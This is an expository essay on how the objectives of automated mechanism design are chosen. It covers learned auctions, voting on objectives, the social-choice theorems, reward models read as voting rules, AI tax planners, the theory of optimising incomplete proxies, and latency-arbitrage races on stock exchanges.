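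A designer can instead learn one part of the objective from people and specify the rest. Peri, Curry and colleagues (2021), in *PreferenceNet*, wanted an advertising auction that people would consider fair, but found no agreed definition of fairness. They showed 345 people in the United States pairs of scenarios in which two demographic groups saw advertisements at different rates, and asked which was fairer. They trained a small network to predict the answers, then trained an auction to score well on predicted fairness, revenue and truthfulness. In auctions with two bidders and two items, every allocation they tested met the standard of fairness derived from the survey.

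The respondents helped define fairness, but the researchers decided how to weigh it against revenue. When choosing which version of a trained auction to keep, they gave fairness a weight of 0.45, truthfulness 0.45 and revenue 0.1. The respondents were not the bidders, and may not have been the people who would see the advertisements. Peri and colleagues caution that the results depend on how survey questions are framed and who is asked.

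The most direct approach is to have participants vote on the objective. *Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework called Social Environment Design, in which participants first vote on what a policymaker should maximise. The options might include the sum of everyone's payoffs, their product, and the payoff of the worst-off person. An AI policymaker then sets the rules of a simulated economy to pursue the chosen goal, and after a while the participants vote again. In the AI Economist, an earlier tax-setting system, the designers fixed the goal. Zhang and colleagues published the framework with code but no experimental results.

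The three people in the earlier example could vote on the objective used to choose between their two plans. The plan that gives them 10, 10 and 1 has the larger sum, while the plan that gives each of them 6 has the larger minimum and the larger product, 216 against 100. If they know which payoffs they would get, the first two will vote to maximise the sum and will win, so the result is the same as if they had voted on the plans. If they vote before knowing who will get the 1, each has a one-in-three chance of getting it, and cautious people might prefer the certain 6. Whoever decides when to hold the vote can therefore affect which objective wins.

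In Zhang and colleagues' framework, the designer also supplies the list of objectives and the voting rule, and may count the policymaker's preferences alongside the participants'.

### Whose views, measured how, combined how

The designers of all these systems faced versions of the same three decisions. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls them standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He is responding to proposals that an AI system should learn its ethics from society so that its developers do not impose their own.

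Self-driving cars illustrate the first two decisions. Driving fast saves the passengers time, while driving slowly uses less energy and so benefits nearly everyone else. A car that learns from its passengers gives no standing to the people outside it. Even with one passenger, the designer must decide how to measure her values. Suppose she cares about the environment but drives fast. Her driving and her opinions about how people ought to drive could each be taken as what she really values, but a car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her opinions will save energy.

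The method of measurement can greatly affect the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that estimated how much less people value gains and losses when they come later. The annual discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing.

Aggregation can also go wrong unintentionally. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, learned from every message it received, and it soon became offensive because a few people sent it many offensive messages. Baum thinks giving each person an equal say might have worked better. But that would cause trouble if AI systems ever had standing, because anyone could copy a system many times and outvote everybody else.

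If a system follows society's values, anyone who wants to influence the system has a reason to change the society. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, which summarizes later work by Baum, gives fertility policy and genocide as extreme examples.

Baum argues that designers cannot leave the three decisions to the process, because it can't start until somebody has made them. A country can vote on who should have the vote, but only existing voters take part, as when men voted to enfranchise women. He accepts that consulting society can reduce how much designers impose their own views, but he thinks the choice between consulting people and programming in an ethical theory often matters less than who counts under either. A vote with proxies for future generations might well lead to the same decisions as a formula that includes their welfare.

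### What the theorems of Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite rule out

Two famous theorems are often taken to show that no vote can reveal what a group wants. Their actual conclusions are narrower. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. If there are at least three options and at least two voters, who may rank the options in any order, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

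- if every voter ranks one option above another, so does the group;
- the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two;
- no voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting between each pair of options satisfies the three conditions but may not produce a ranking. Suppose three participants rank three possible objectives for a mechanism.

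| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | Total value | Worst-off person | Revenue |
| Participant 2 | Worst-off person | Revenue | Total value |
| Participant 3 | Revenue | Total value | Worst-off person |

Maximizing total value beats helping the worst-off person by two votes to one, helping the worst-off person beats raising revenue, and raising revenue beats maximizing total value. If a designer puts two of these objectives to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. She can therefore get the result she wants by choosing the order of the votes, without changing any ballots.

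Arrow's theorem does not show that every group has such cycles, and Koster and colleagues found none when they ran every candidate rule against every other. The theorem also does not cover votes between two options, or groups whose rankings follow certain patterns. For example, suppose participants must choose a number between 0 and 1 for how much weight total value gets relative to the worst-off person, and each has a favourite number and likes others less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, the median favourite beats any other number in a majority vote.

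Using the median also gives participants no reason to misreport what they want. If five people want 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the median is 0.3 and the average is 0.4. The person who wants 0.8 can raise the average to 0.44 by claiming to want 1, but the median stays at 0.3 whatever she claims above 0.3. Zhang and colleagues use an average in their example, a simulated apple-picking economy where the weight on total output equals the agents' average selfishness. They leave honest voting for future work.

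The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules without payments that choose among three or more attainable options, allow any ranking and don't use chance. Every such rule except a dictatorship gives some voter a reason to misreport in some situation. The theorem doesn't show that such situations are common or that voters would recognise them. It doesn't apply to the votes in Democratic AI, where players chose between two rules and a lottery picked one with probability equal to its share of the vote. Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice gives voters no reason to misreport even with more than two options, but it may select an objective that almost everybody dislikes.

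Payments can also keep people honest, as in the VCG mechanism. But a designer who used VCG to choose the objective would already be assuming that the group should maximise total value in money, which is one of the objectives the participants are meant to choose between.

Both theorems therefore leave many workable voting rules. But a designer cannot defend hers as the only one with every desirable property, because no rule has them all when there are three or more options and voters may rank the options in any order.

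### The vote inside a language model's training

Developers of language models already combine people's views on a large scale, often without describing it as voting. In the usual method, annotators compare pairs of answers to the same question. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot in the loss function". The loss function is the quantity that developers try to minimise in training.

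*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) finds that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the standard method of training that model on annotators' preferences ranks answers as a voting rule called the *Borda count* would. It ranks each answer by how often a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

Suppose three of five annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. But all five prefer B to C, while only three prefer A to C, so B gets the highest score. If nobody had generated answer C, A would have scored higher than B. This breaks Arrow's second condition, so the choice of answers to compare can affect what the model learns. Halpern and colleagues explain that even adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores.

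Many developers treat disagreement among annotators as noise and first replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice. This apparent data cleaning changes the voting rule, so that answers now rank by how many pairs they win. A wins both of its pairs and comes first, which reverses the result for the same five people.

The number of questions each annotator answers also limits which objectives developers can pursue. A developer who collects only one comparison per person to save money may rule out some objectives without knowing it. With one comparison each, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views, so the developer cannot pursue an objective that favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person would be enough, under fairly mild assumptions.

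Some developers instead write a "constitution", a list of principles for the model to follow. Halpern and colleagues observe that this moves the problem "one level up", because somebody still has to combine people's views about the principles and resolve conflicts between them.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) call for public input throughout development, from whether to build a system at all to its data, design and training goals. They accept that different groups may deserve more weight at different stages. To stop developers from settling these weights alone, they suggest deciding them democratically too, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers, though somebody would then have to decide how to select the council.

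### Choosing how to choose

Asking participants to choose the objective leads to a regress. A group needs an objective to choose an outcome, and it needs a voting rule, an electorate and a list of options to choose that objective by vote. It can vote on these three things as well, but only under some earlier rule.

When a group votes on its own voting rule, the rule it starts with can permanently affect the outcome. Suppose three members of a five-person committee want to make decisions by simple majority and two want to require a two-thirds majority. If the committee already uses simple majorities, the three have enough votes to keep that rule. If it already requires two thirds, they don't have enough votes to change it. The committee keeps whichever rule it started with, although the members' opinions are the same in both cases.

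Agreeing on principles first does not necessarily help. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, study a procedure in which a group ranks its principles and settles each case by the first principle that determines an answer. They show that the resulting decisions can violate the principles used to make them. Suppose the first principle permits rules 1 and 2, which agree on case A but disagree on case B, and the second principle permits only rule 3. The first principle determines the answer in case A, and the second determines it in case B. If rule 3 agrees with rule 1 on case B, the two decisions together match rule 1, which the second principle forbids.

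The regress shows that a designer cannot hand over every choice, but there are reasons to think that each step often leaves less to choose than the one before. A group can use one voting rule for thousands of decisions, whereas the designer of an affine maximiser may have to supply more than a hundred numbers for a single decision.

Procedures can also be easier to agree on. People who want different outcomes today may accept the same procedure because they do not know which side they will be on in later votes. When there are only two options, they may have little to discuss. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority voting is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats both options alike, and always breaks a tie in favour of an option that gains support. Most people would accept those principles for most decisions, though the principles do not settle who may vote or which two options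 are on the ballot.

A group can also ignore the remaining disagreement about procedure if every serious proposal leads to the same result, such as total value winning. It can check this by counting the same ballots in several ways. In the example with five annotators, the methods give different results, so the group would at least learn that it had to choose between them.

Legitimacy is also a good reason to let participants choose the objective, even though the designer still has some decisions to make. Baum describes the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and that developers have no right to a larger vote than anyone else. People who lose a fair vote may have reason to accept a result that they would reject if an engineer had chosen it.

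The participants' agreement is a weaker reason to accept an objective when the vote excludes people who bear the consequences. If the three participants in the power-plant example choose the objective unanimously, they have a good answer to one another's complaints, but not to those of the residents downwind. The designer decided whether to invite the residents before anyone voted, and the participants' agreement cannot make that decision legitimate.

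## AI systems as designers of market rules

Computers already search for auction rules and tax schedules, and some of the rules they find outperform any that economists had worked out by hand. An AI system might make any choices that voters cannot make for the designer, but according to the fourth premise, this would only move those choices again, to whoever sets the system's target or its training.

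### How a computer searches for a rule

The computer starts with a family of rules that it can vary by changing numbers called *parameters*. It simulates participants under one rule, lets them adapt, and scores the result. It then changes the parameters in whichever direction raises the score, and repeats until the score stops rising.

In the example of the seller with two bidders, whose values may fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the computer adjusts her reserve price while the simulated bidders bid truthfully. If the score is revenue, a reserve of 0.2 scores 0.363 on average and a reserve of 0.3 scores 0.387, so the computer raises the reserve. It settles at 0.5, because revenue falls beyond that point. If the programmer changes one line so that the score is the winner's value instead of the price the winner pays, a reserve of 0.2 scores 0.661 and a reserve of 0.3 scores 0.649, so the computer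 lowers the reserve until it reaches zero. The bidders, the family of rules and the search procedure are the same in both runs.

*Automated Mechanism Design* (Curry, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the general problem by a probability distribution over participants' types and a "performance goal". Many programs search only among affine maximisers, because these are truthful whatever the weights and bonuses. In the example with 100 participants and 10 outcomes, such a program could fill in all 108 numbers, so the designer would not have to set each one. But the program compares settings only by the performance goal, so the designer must still choose that goal, and this choice affects all 108 numbers.

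### Auctions that neural networks learn

The method has had its clearest successes with revenue. Myerson found the revenue-maximising auction for a single item in 1981, but decades later economists still had no complete answer for two bidders and two items. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) introduced RegretNet, a neural network trained to find good auctions for such cases. The network takes in all the bids and outputs each bidder's payment and chance of getting each item. It never charges a bidder more than the value her bid places on her expected share, so an honest bidder does not lose on average by taking part.

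Nothing in the network guarantees truthfulness, so the training has to encourage it. For each sample of bidders' values, a second search looks for the lie that would gain each bidder the most. That gain is the bidder's *regret*. In simplified form, training then minimises

$$-\,(\text{average revenue}) \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i \times (\text{average regret of bidder } i).$$

The first term is the seller's objective, with a minus sign because training minimizes the whole expression. The second term penalizes gains from lying, and $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the penalty.

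For the three bidders with values of 90, 60 and 30, a rule that makes the winner pay her own bid collects 90, because training feeds the network true values. But she could have bid just over 60 and gained almost 30, so her regret is about 30 and the total is $-90 + 30\lambda$. A second-price auction collects 60 with no regret, for a total of −60. Training favours the first rule if $\lambda$ is below 1 and the second if it is above 1.

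Dütting and colleagues use a procedure that raises the penalty while regret remains, which brings the network close to truthfulness, but researchers still choose some settings by hand. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) explains that the penalty's starting values and growth rate control the trade-off between revenue and regret. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) sets the largest tolerable regret at 0.0001.

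RegretNet reproduced essentially all the known solutions for several items, and it found auctions for up to five bidders and ten items. For two bidders and three items, an older method took 69 hours, while RegretNet found an auction with lower regret in just over nine. None of these results required evaluating whether sellers should maximise revenue.

Other researchers chose to add fairness to the objective their networks are trained to optimize. Examples are *ProportionNet* (2020) and the survey-trained PreferenceNet, which *A Survey of Online Auction Mechanism Design Using Deep Learning Approaches* (2021) describes as an extension of RegretNet.

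### The AI Economist and its score

A seller usually knows that she wants revenue, whereas governments disagree about what taxes should achieve. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an artificial planner to set income taxes in a small simulated economy. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The least skilled builders earn 10 coins per house and the most skilled earn 30. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets ten times in each run, and the agents share the tax revenue equally. The planner can see incomes and trades but not skills.

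The agents and the planner learn together by trial and error. Each agent learns to get more coins for less work, and high earners learned to cut their tax bills by moving income from one year to another. The planner learns to raise its score, which the researchers defined in two alternative ways. One is an average of the agents' utilities, weighted towards agents with lower incomes. The other is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all have the same.

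Suppose two agents have 75 and 25 coins in one economy, so productivity is 100, equality is 0.5, and productivity times equality is 50. In another economy they have 33 and 27 coins, so productivity is 60, equality is 0.9, and the product is 54. The second economy scores higher, although the poorer agent has only 2 coins more and the richer one has 42 fewer.

| Score | 75 and 25 coins | 33 and 27 coins | Winner |
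|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity alone | 100 | 60 | First economy |
| Equality × productivity | 50 | 54 | Second economy |
| Square root of equality × productivity | 70.7 | 56.9 | First economy |

A designer who takes the square root of equality before multiplying therefore reverses the ranking. The second economy ranks higher only if the exponent on equality is above about 0.87. An exponent of 1 is the simplest choice, but that is not evidence that it matches what anybody wants.

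Some algebra shows whose coins the product counts. If agent $i$ has $C_i$ coins and there are $N$ agents, then

$$\text{equality} \times \text{productivity} \;=\; \frac{2}{N-1} \sum_{i<j} \min(C_i, C_j).$$

The formula takes the smaller holding from every pair of agents. The richest agent never has the smaller holding, so her coins add nothing to the score. With four agents, a coin counts for 2 if it belongs to the poorest, 4/3 if it belongs to the second poorest, and 2/3 if it belongs to the second richest. The planner still benefits when the richest agent works, because it can tax her and share out the proceeds. A designer might defend these weights, but few people would guess them from a score that seems to balance two goals.

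Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a free market without taxes, US federal tax rates and a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With four agents, the planner beat the Saez formula by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on weighted utility. The Saez formula always did better than the US rates on weighted utility, but the US rates often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. The choice of score therefore affected even the ranking of the two human-designed taxes. Zheng and colleagues count it as an advantage that the designer "is free to choose any policy objective".

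### What later tax planners did with the score

Two tax planners from 2025 kept equality times productivity as the objective, and a third replaced it. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a planner called SWM-AP in the AI Economist's world with four agents. SWM-AP infers hidden traits, such as skill, from the agents' behavior to help predict how they will respond to a tax. It scored higher on equality times productivity than two standard learning methods, PPO and MBPO. It matched PPO's productivity with considerably more equality, while MBPO gained equality but lost a lot of productivity. In their general theory, however, Zhang and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of all agents' returns. A planner that only added up coins would choose the economy with 75 and 25.

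In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a language model as the planner and language models to simulate 50 households over 120 months. They scored the results by equality times productivity, with productivity now meaning average wealth. After about 40 months, TaxAgent scored higher than the Saez formula, US federal rates and a free market. Wang and colleagues argue that a language model can design taxes without "contentious welfare calculations", but they directed the model towards equality and productivity, and they needed a welfare calculation to show that it outperformed the alternatives. Their score also left out inflation, which was about 8% under TaxAgent, higher than under the Saez formula.

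In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model set taxes for 100 simulated workers based on US census data. Their score divides each worker's utility by her pre-tax income and adds up the results, much like the AI Economist's weighted average. A unit of utility therefore counts ten times as much for someone who earns $20,000 as for someone who earns $200,000. It also counts twice as much for a worker who halves her hours, and so her income, whether she is ill or chooses to work less.

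With the seven US tax brackets, the language model's taxes scored 93% higher than actual US rates, while a Saez-type schedule that the researchers found by adjusting tax rates step by step scored 114% higher. Another Saez schedule also beat the model's taxes in a simpler test with three brackets, although the paper's abstract reports an improvement on Saez solutions. The model is therefore good at searching for tax schedules but is not yet the best method, even by the score its designers gave it.

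Whoever builds the simulation influences the rules it produces, because the simulated people can matter as much as the score. In the AI Economist, the free market always had the highest productivity, because taxes discourage work. In TaxAgent's economy, the free market had low productivity as well as low equality. The two projects measure productivity differently, but planners trained in these two simulations could still learn opposite lessons about taxation.

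### A planner for a shared resource

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI planner on real people, whereas the tax planners governed only simulated ones. Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, the planner hands out units from the pool, and each player decides how many to keep and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%, though the pool can never exceed 200, and the game ends early if the pool runs out. The researchers had rewarded Democratic AI for winning votes, but they rewarded this planner for the total that players kept over the whole game.

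The planner learned to cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then to draw them back with a generous offer. In the first experiment, players kept about 150% more in total than under the best of three fixed rules, which allocated units in proportion to what each player had last returned. They also ended up more equal, with a Gini index (where 0 means perfect equality) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The researchers had not rewarded equality, which probably arose because a player who receives nothing can return nothing, so keeping everyone in the game raises the total. Optimizing a score can therefore also promote a value the score leaves out, if that value helps raise the score.

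Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner. It allocates units almost in proportion to past returns and moves towards equal shares only when the pool is nearly full. With 180 units in the pool, it divides only about 10% of them equally. After retraining on more data, the planner beat this rule on total earnings, its own measure of success, but produced less equality. Players still clearly preferred the simple rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand. Part of that preference may come from the explanations of the fixed rules that the researchers gave players when they first tested the simple rule.

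In the PNAS review *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), several of these researchers discuss the choice of objective and raise the same questions as Baum about whose views to count and how to combine them. They recommend choosing stakeholders carefully, developing better voting rules and using machine learning to help select representatives. They add that training on votes or numerical rewards captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership. The AI Economist's score did not measure public acceptance, and they doubt the public would accept its taxes, which exceeded 50% at every level of income and reached 80% for lower earners.

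### Language models that write the rules

Most of these planners choose numbers, but many real rules are written as text. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), a language model proposes hospital policies as short, human-readable programs. A simulation runs each program with providers who adapt to it, and scores the result under constraints on safety, access to care and distortion. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes a similar method for AI agents whose rules are in ordinary language. A language model's comments on a rule replace the numerical update, but the calculation still includes "system losses", which somebody has to define.

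A language model can also write the score. The healthcare paper cites Eureka, a 2024 system in which a language model wrote reward functions for robots. On most tasks, these functions outperformed ones written by human experts. But to show this, the researchers needed a separate measure of how well the robots did each task.

In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose markets in which AI systems perform or adapt the main functions, including setting prices, gathering information, settling claims and matching orders. They simulated a prediction market and tuned these functions together towards a "declared" objective for the whole market, such as the accuracy of its prices after costs. The market scored 79% higher on this objective than when each function was tuned for its own goal.

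One change was to process orders in batches instead of continuously. With simple simulated traders, batches turned slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2. When Claude models read the news on behalf of traders, batches still raised the objective in all six simulated markets but no longer protected the slow traders. Chen and colleagues' formal statement of the problem includes a constraint that nobody should fall below a reference level, such as their outcome in the existing market. They need this constraint because, as the experiment shows, the objective can improve without slow traders sharing in the gain.

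Much of this remains experimental. As of March 2025, Curry and colleagues knew of no important real-world mechanism designed with very general automated methods.

### Whether an AI designer could find the objective itself

A defender of AI designers can reply that these systems had fixed scores only because researchers chose to build them that way. An experienced official who is asked for a fair tax works out what people mean without a formula, by watching them, asking questions and thinking ahead. A capable AI system might do all of this better.

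SWM-AP shows that a planner can learn hidden facts about people from their behaviour. But the planner infers traits that help predict what people will do, and takes the objective as given. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that behaviour often isn't enough to identify what people want, and that predictions can fail badly in new conditions. Even a perfect account of each participant's values would not include the weights for combining them. An AI system could look for those weights in a government's past decisions, but it would need to know which decisions were deliberate. A system that studied Boston's school software before 2013 would have concluded that the city wanted to give walk-zone children almost no advantage, when officials believed they were doing the opposite.

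Staying uncertain about the objective would guard against some of these mistakes. Suppose an AI designer thinks there is a 60% chance that equality times productivity is the right score, and a 40% chance that the version with the square root is. Weighted by those chances, the economy with 75 and 25 coins scores 58.3 on average, the one with 33 and 27 scores 55.2, and a third with 52 and 28 scores 60.4. The third economy is the best under equality times productivity and second best under the square-root version, so an uncertain designer has good reason to choose it. A designer who was sure of the square-root version would choose the economy with 75 and 25 coins instead.

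Somebody still has to supply the list of candidate scores, their starting probabilities and a way to compare points on different scales. If the third economy were unavailable, averaging the scores would select 75 and 25, while acting on the more probable score would select 33 and 27. If every candidate score leaves out the residents downwind of plant A, the average does too. None of the planners described here was uncertain about its own score, so their results provide little evidence of how well this approach would work.

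An uncertain designer could also ask people for their views. Tacchetti and colleagues describe projects that surveyed people on how an algorithm should match donations to recipients or rank patients waiting for a kidney. Such surveys can reveal considerations missing from the score. But somebody still has to decide whom to ask, and Tacchetti and colleagues point out that people may try to sway a mechanism if they know their behaviour will train it.

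AI systems can also misunderstand much simpler wishes. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents swapped books on behalf of 201 people. The results scored 0.55 on a scale based on the participants' own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Poor representation of what the participants wanted accounted for 85% of the shortfall.

The evidence is more encouraging that AI systems can notice effects people have missed. In the AI Economist, a higher tax rate in the second-highest bracket reduced the incomes of the two least skilled agents, who never earned enough to pay it, because the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone and prices fell. The Saez formula leaves out such interactions. A computer could also have exposed Boston's mistake over the order of seats by rerunning the assignment, years before anyone did. Many omissions occur because designers don't know about such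 effects, and an AI designer that routinely looked for them could make the specification problem considerably smaller.

An AI designer would still have to decide how much each effect counts. As Chen and colleagues write, "Deciding whose interests count requires more than greater capability." Wang and colleagues reported TaxAgent's inflation and called it healthy, but this did not change the score. An AI designer that discovers the harm from plant A needs a numerical value for that harm, or a constraint on it, before the discovery can change which plant wins.

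An AI system could make these judgements itself. A language model asked for a fair market will act on some idea of fairness that comes from its training. Under the fourth premise, this counts as developers setting the target, but that may stretch the word "setting" too far. Parents who raise a future legislator do not thereby write the laws. If developers cannot foresee which idea of fairness their training will produce, they have not specified an objective in any useful sense, and the problem has gone unaddressed instead of moving to them. The premise survives in a weaker form, which is that whoever puts the system in charge accepts the objective it pursues, knowingly or not. That objective may be wrong, and to check it beforehand, they need at least a rough idea of what they want the rules to achieve.

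## How a designer's omission spreads

In the power-plant example, leaving out the harm downwind leaves the people affected 3 units worse off in total, because the mechanism selects plant A instead of plant B. If the city builds one plant and never uses the mechanism again, the damage ends there. In an institution that keeps running, the damage can grow in at least four ways. Optimisation worsens what the objective leaves out in order to improve what it includes. Participants adapt by investing in whatever the rule rewards. Other designers copy the rule. Nobody sees the loss, because the mechanism records only what participants are asked to report.

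### Optimising an incomplete score

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a human who gives a robot a score to maximise. The human's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but the score, or *proxy*, covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once those run out, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Lowering an omitted attribute doesn't reduce the robot's score. So if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could lower one further and raise its score again.

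That may be tolerable if the lowest possible level is not very low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which it is intolerable. Suppose that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. Then a robot pursuing any continuous proxy that omits at least one attribute and rises with each attribute it covers will eventually push the human's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The closed and bounded condition is also necessary, because where it fails, a robot can pursue some incomplete proxy indefinitely without this result.

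A case with two attributes shows how this works. Suppose a city cares about industrial output $x$ and air quality $y$, which compete for resources so that $x + y \leq 4$. Its utility is

$$U = -\left(2^{-x} + 2^{-y}\right),$$

so each extra point of either attribute halves what the city loses through that attribute. The scales are arbitrary, and levels can fall below zero. The city starts with an output of 0 and air quality of 4, and it rewards its planners for output alone.

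| Output (the score) | Air quality | City's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −16.00 |

At first the score and the city's utility rise together, so anyone who judged the scheme by its early results would approve of it. After the second row, the score keeps rising while utility falls. The final outcome depends on how far air quality can drop. The city finishes at about −0.63, which is better than where it started, if air quality cannot drop below 1, but about fifteen times worse off if it can drop to −4.

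Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, total utility eventually falls below its starting level.

The model has one robot, whereas a mechanism has many participants, none of whom has to care about the designer's score. But the theorem covers any process that keeps raising the score until it can go no higher, regardless of how the process works. A city that allocates industrial sites year after year, and adjusts its rules to increase total reported value, comes much closer to such a process than a single choice among three plants does.

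The proposed remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. At each review, the human chooses the attributes that currently matter most to her, relative to the resources they use, and builds the proxy from those. If the robot doesn't waste resources and the world hasn't changed much since the last review, a higher score means higher utility. In the example, a point of output is worth 16 times as much as a point of air quality at the start, so the city should reward output. When both are at 2, a point of each is worth the same, and the city should stop rewarding output.

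This works only if the robot is slow compared with the reviews. If output rises by one point between reviews, the city can stop at 2. If output rises by six, it will be at 6 and air quality at −2 by the first review. Switching the reward to air quality for the next period would move the city six points back, to where it began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that holds every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. They expect this to be hard, because there are many omitted attributes and the designer does not know them all.

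### A race measured in microseconds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume fixed trade-offs between attributes, but participants can change them. Suppose the participants in the power-plant example can redesign plant A. Leaving out a filter saves them 2 units and raises the harm downwind from 4 to 14. The new design scores 17 and wins, and the total for everyone affected falls from 11 to 3. The omission now affects what engineers design as well as which design the city picks.

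Stock exchanges show the same thing on a much larger scale. Most match orders continuously, one message at a time. Trading firms post *quotes*, standing offers to buy or sell at a stated price. The best price has priority, and ties go to the earliest order. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this rule creates a race for speed even when every firm has the same information.

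Suppose a firm has posted a quote to sell 100 shares at £10.01 when public news makes them worth £10.05. It and nine other firms see the news at the same instant. The quoting firm tries to cancel, and the other nine try to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so if the firms are equally fast, the cancellation comes first only one time in ten. Otherwise the quoting firm loses £4 to the firm whose order comes first. Traders call this *sniping*, and economists call the profit *latency arbitrage*. To cover such losses, firms that post quotes widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, and investors pay the difference.

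Each of the nine snipers gains 40p on average. A firm whose message arrived a few microseconds before the others would gain the whole £4 almost every time, so it has good reason to pay for faster equipment. Its rivals have the same reason, and once they catch up, each firm again wins one race in ten but now has the equipment to pay for. No firm can safely stay out of this spending, because a slow firm's quotes are the easiest to snipe.

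Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, list firms' purchases, including microwave links between financial centres, undersea cables, trading programs built into hardware, and property next to exchanges or on their roofs. In about a decade, firms went from measuring the race in thousandths of a second to measuring it in millionths and even billionths.

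Aquilina and colleagues measured these races on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the exchange processed a message that arrived slightly later first, because of small random delays in its computers. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares.

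The average race was worth only about £2, but races added up to roughly £1,000 a day in each company's shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage costs other traders about 0.005% of the value of their trades, or 50p on a trade of £10,000. They calculate that removing it would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is the least certain, because they extrapolated it from a single exchange.

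The race has also affected which firms do well. Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses. They did about 80% of the sniping by volume, while firms outside the six had posted 58% of all sniped quotes.

Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic trading clearly lowered the cost of trading, so investors still gained overall, though less than they would have without the omission. Many of the people who pay for the omission take part in the mechanism, unlike those harmed by plant A. Every investor who pays a wider spread has a reason to want the race to stop, but none of them can stop it by trading differently.

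### The same rule in market after market

*Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) describes how the continuous order book became the leading design when exchanges replaced their trading floors with computers. Shares, futures, currencies and government bonds now trade mostly electronically. An exchange that adopted the design had little reason to re-examine it, since it seemed to work elsewhere. Similarly, researchers who build tax planners have reused the AI Economist's score, equality times productivity.

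Copying a market design can worsen the effects of its omission in markets that already use it. In 2021 the United States had 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 other venues trading the same shares. When the price of a share moves on one of them, the quotes on all the others become out of date, and firms race to snipe those too. Firms also race across related assets. If the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 index jumps in Chicago, they race to snipe quotes for funds that track the index and for futures on foreign share indices. Each market that adopts the continuous rule therefore adds to the races in markets that already use it, and one price change can cause losses in many markets at once.

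When many markets copy a design, an omission in it becomes harder to detect because few markets with a different rule remain for comparison. Taiwan, one of the exceptions, traded shares in periodic auctions until 2020, and economists have learned a good deal from its switch to continuous trading.

### What the records leave out

After the VCG mechanism selects plant A, its records contain nine honest reports, a total value of 15 and a payment of 5. An auditor could check every figure and find nothing wrong, even though the harm downwind is missing from the records. Boston's monitoring similarly missed the problem with its walk-zone seats.

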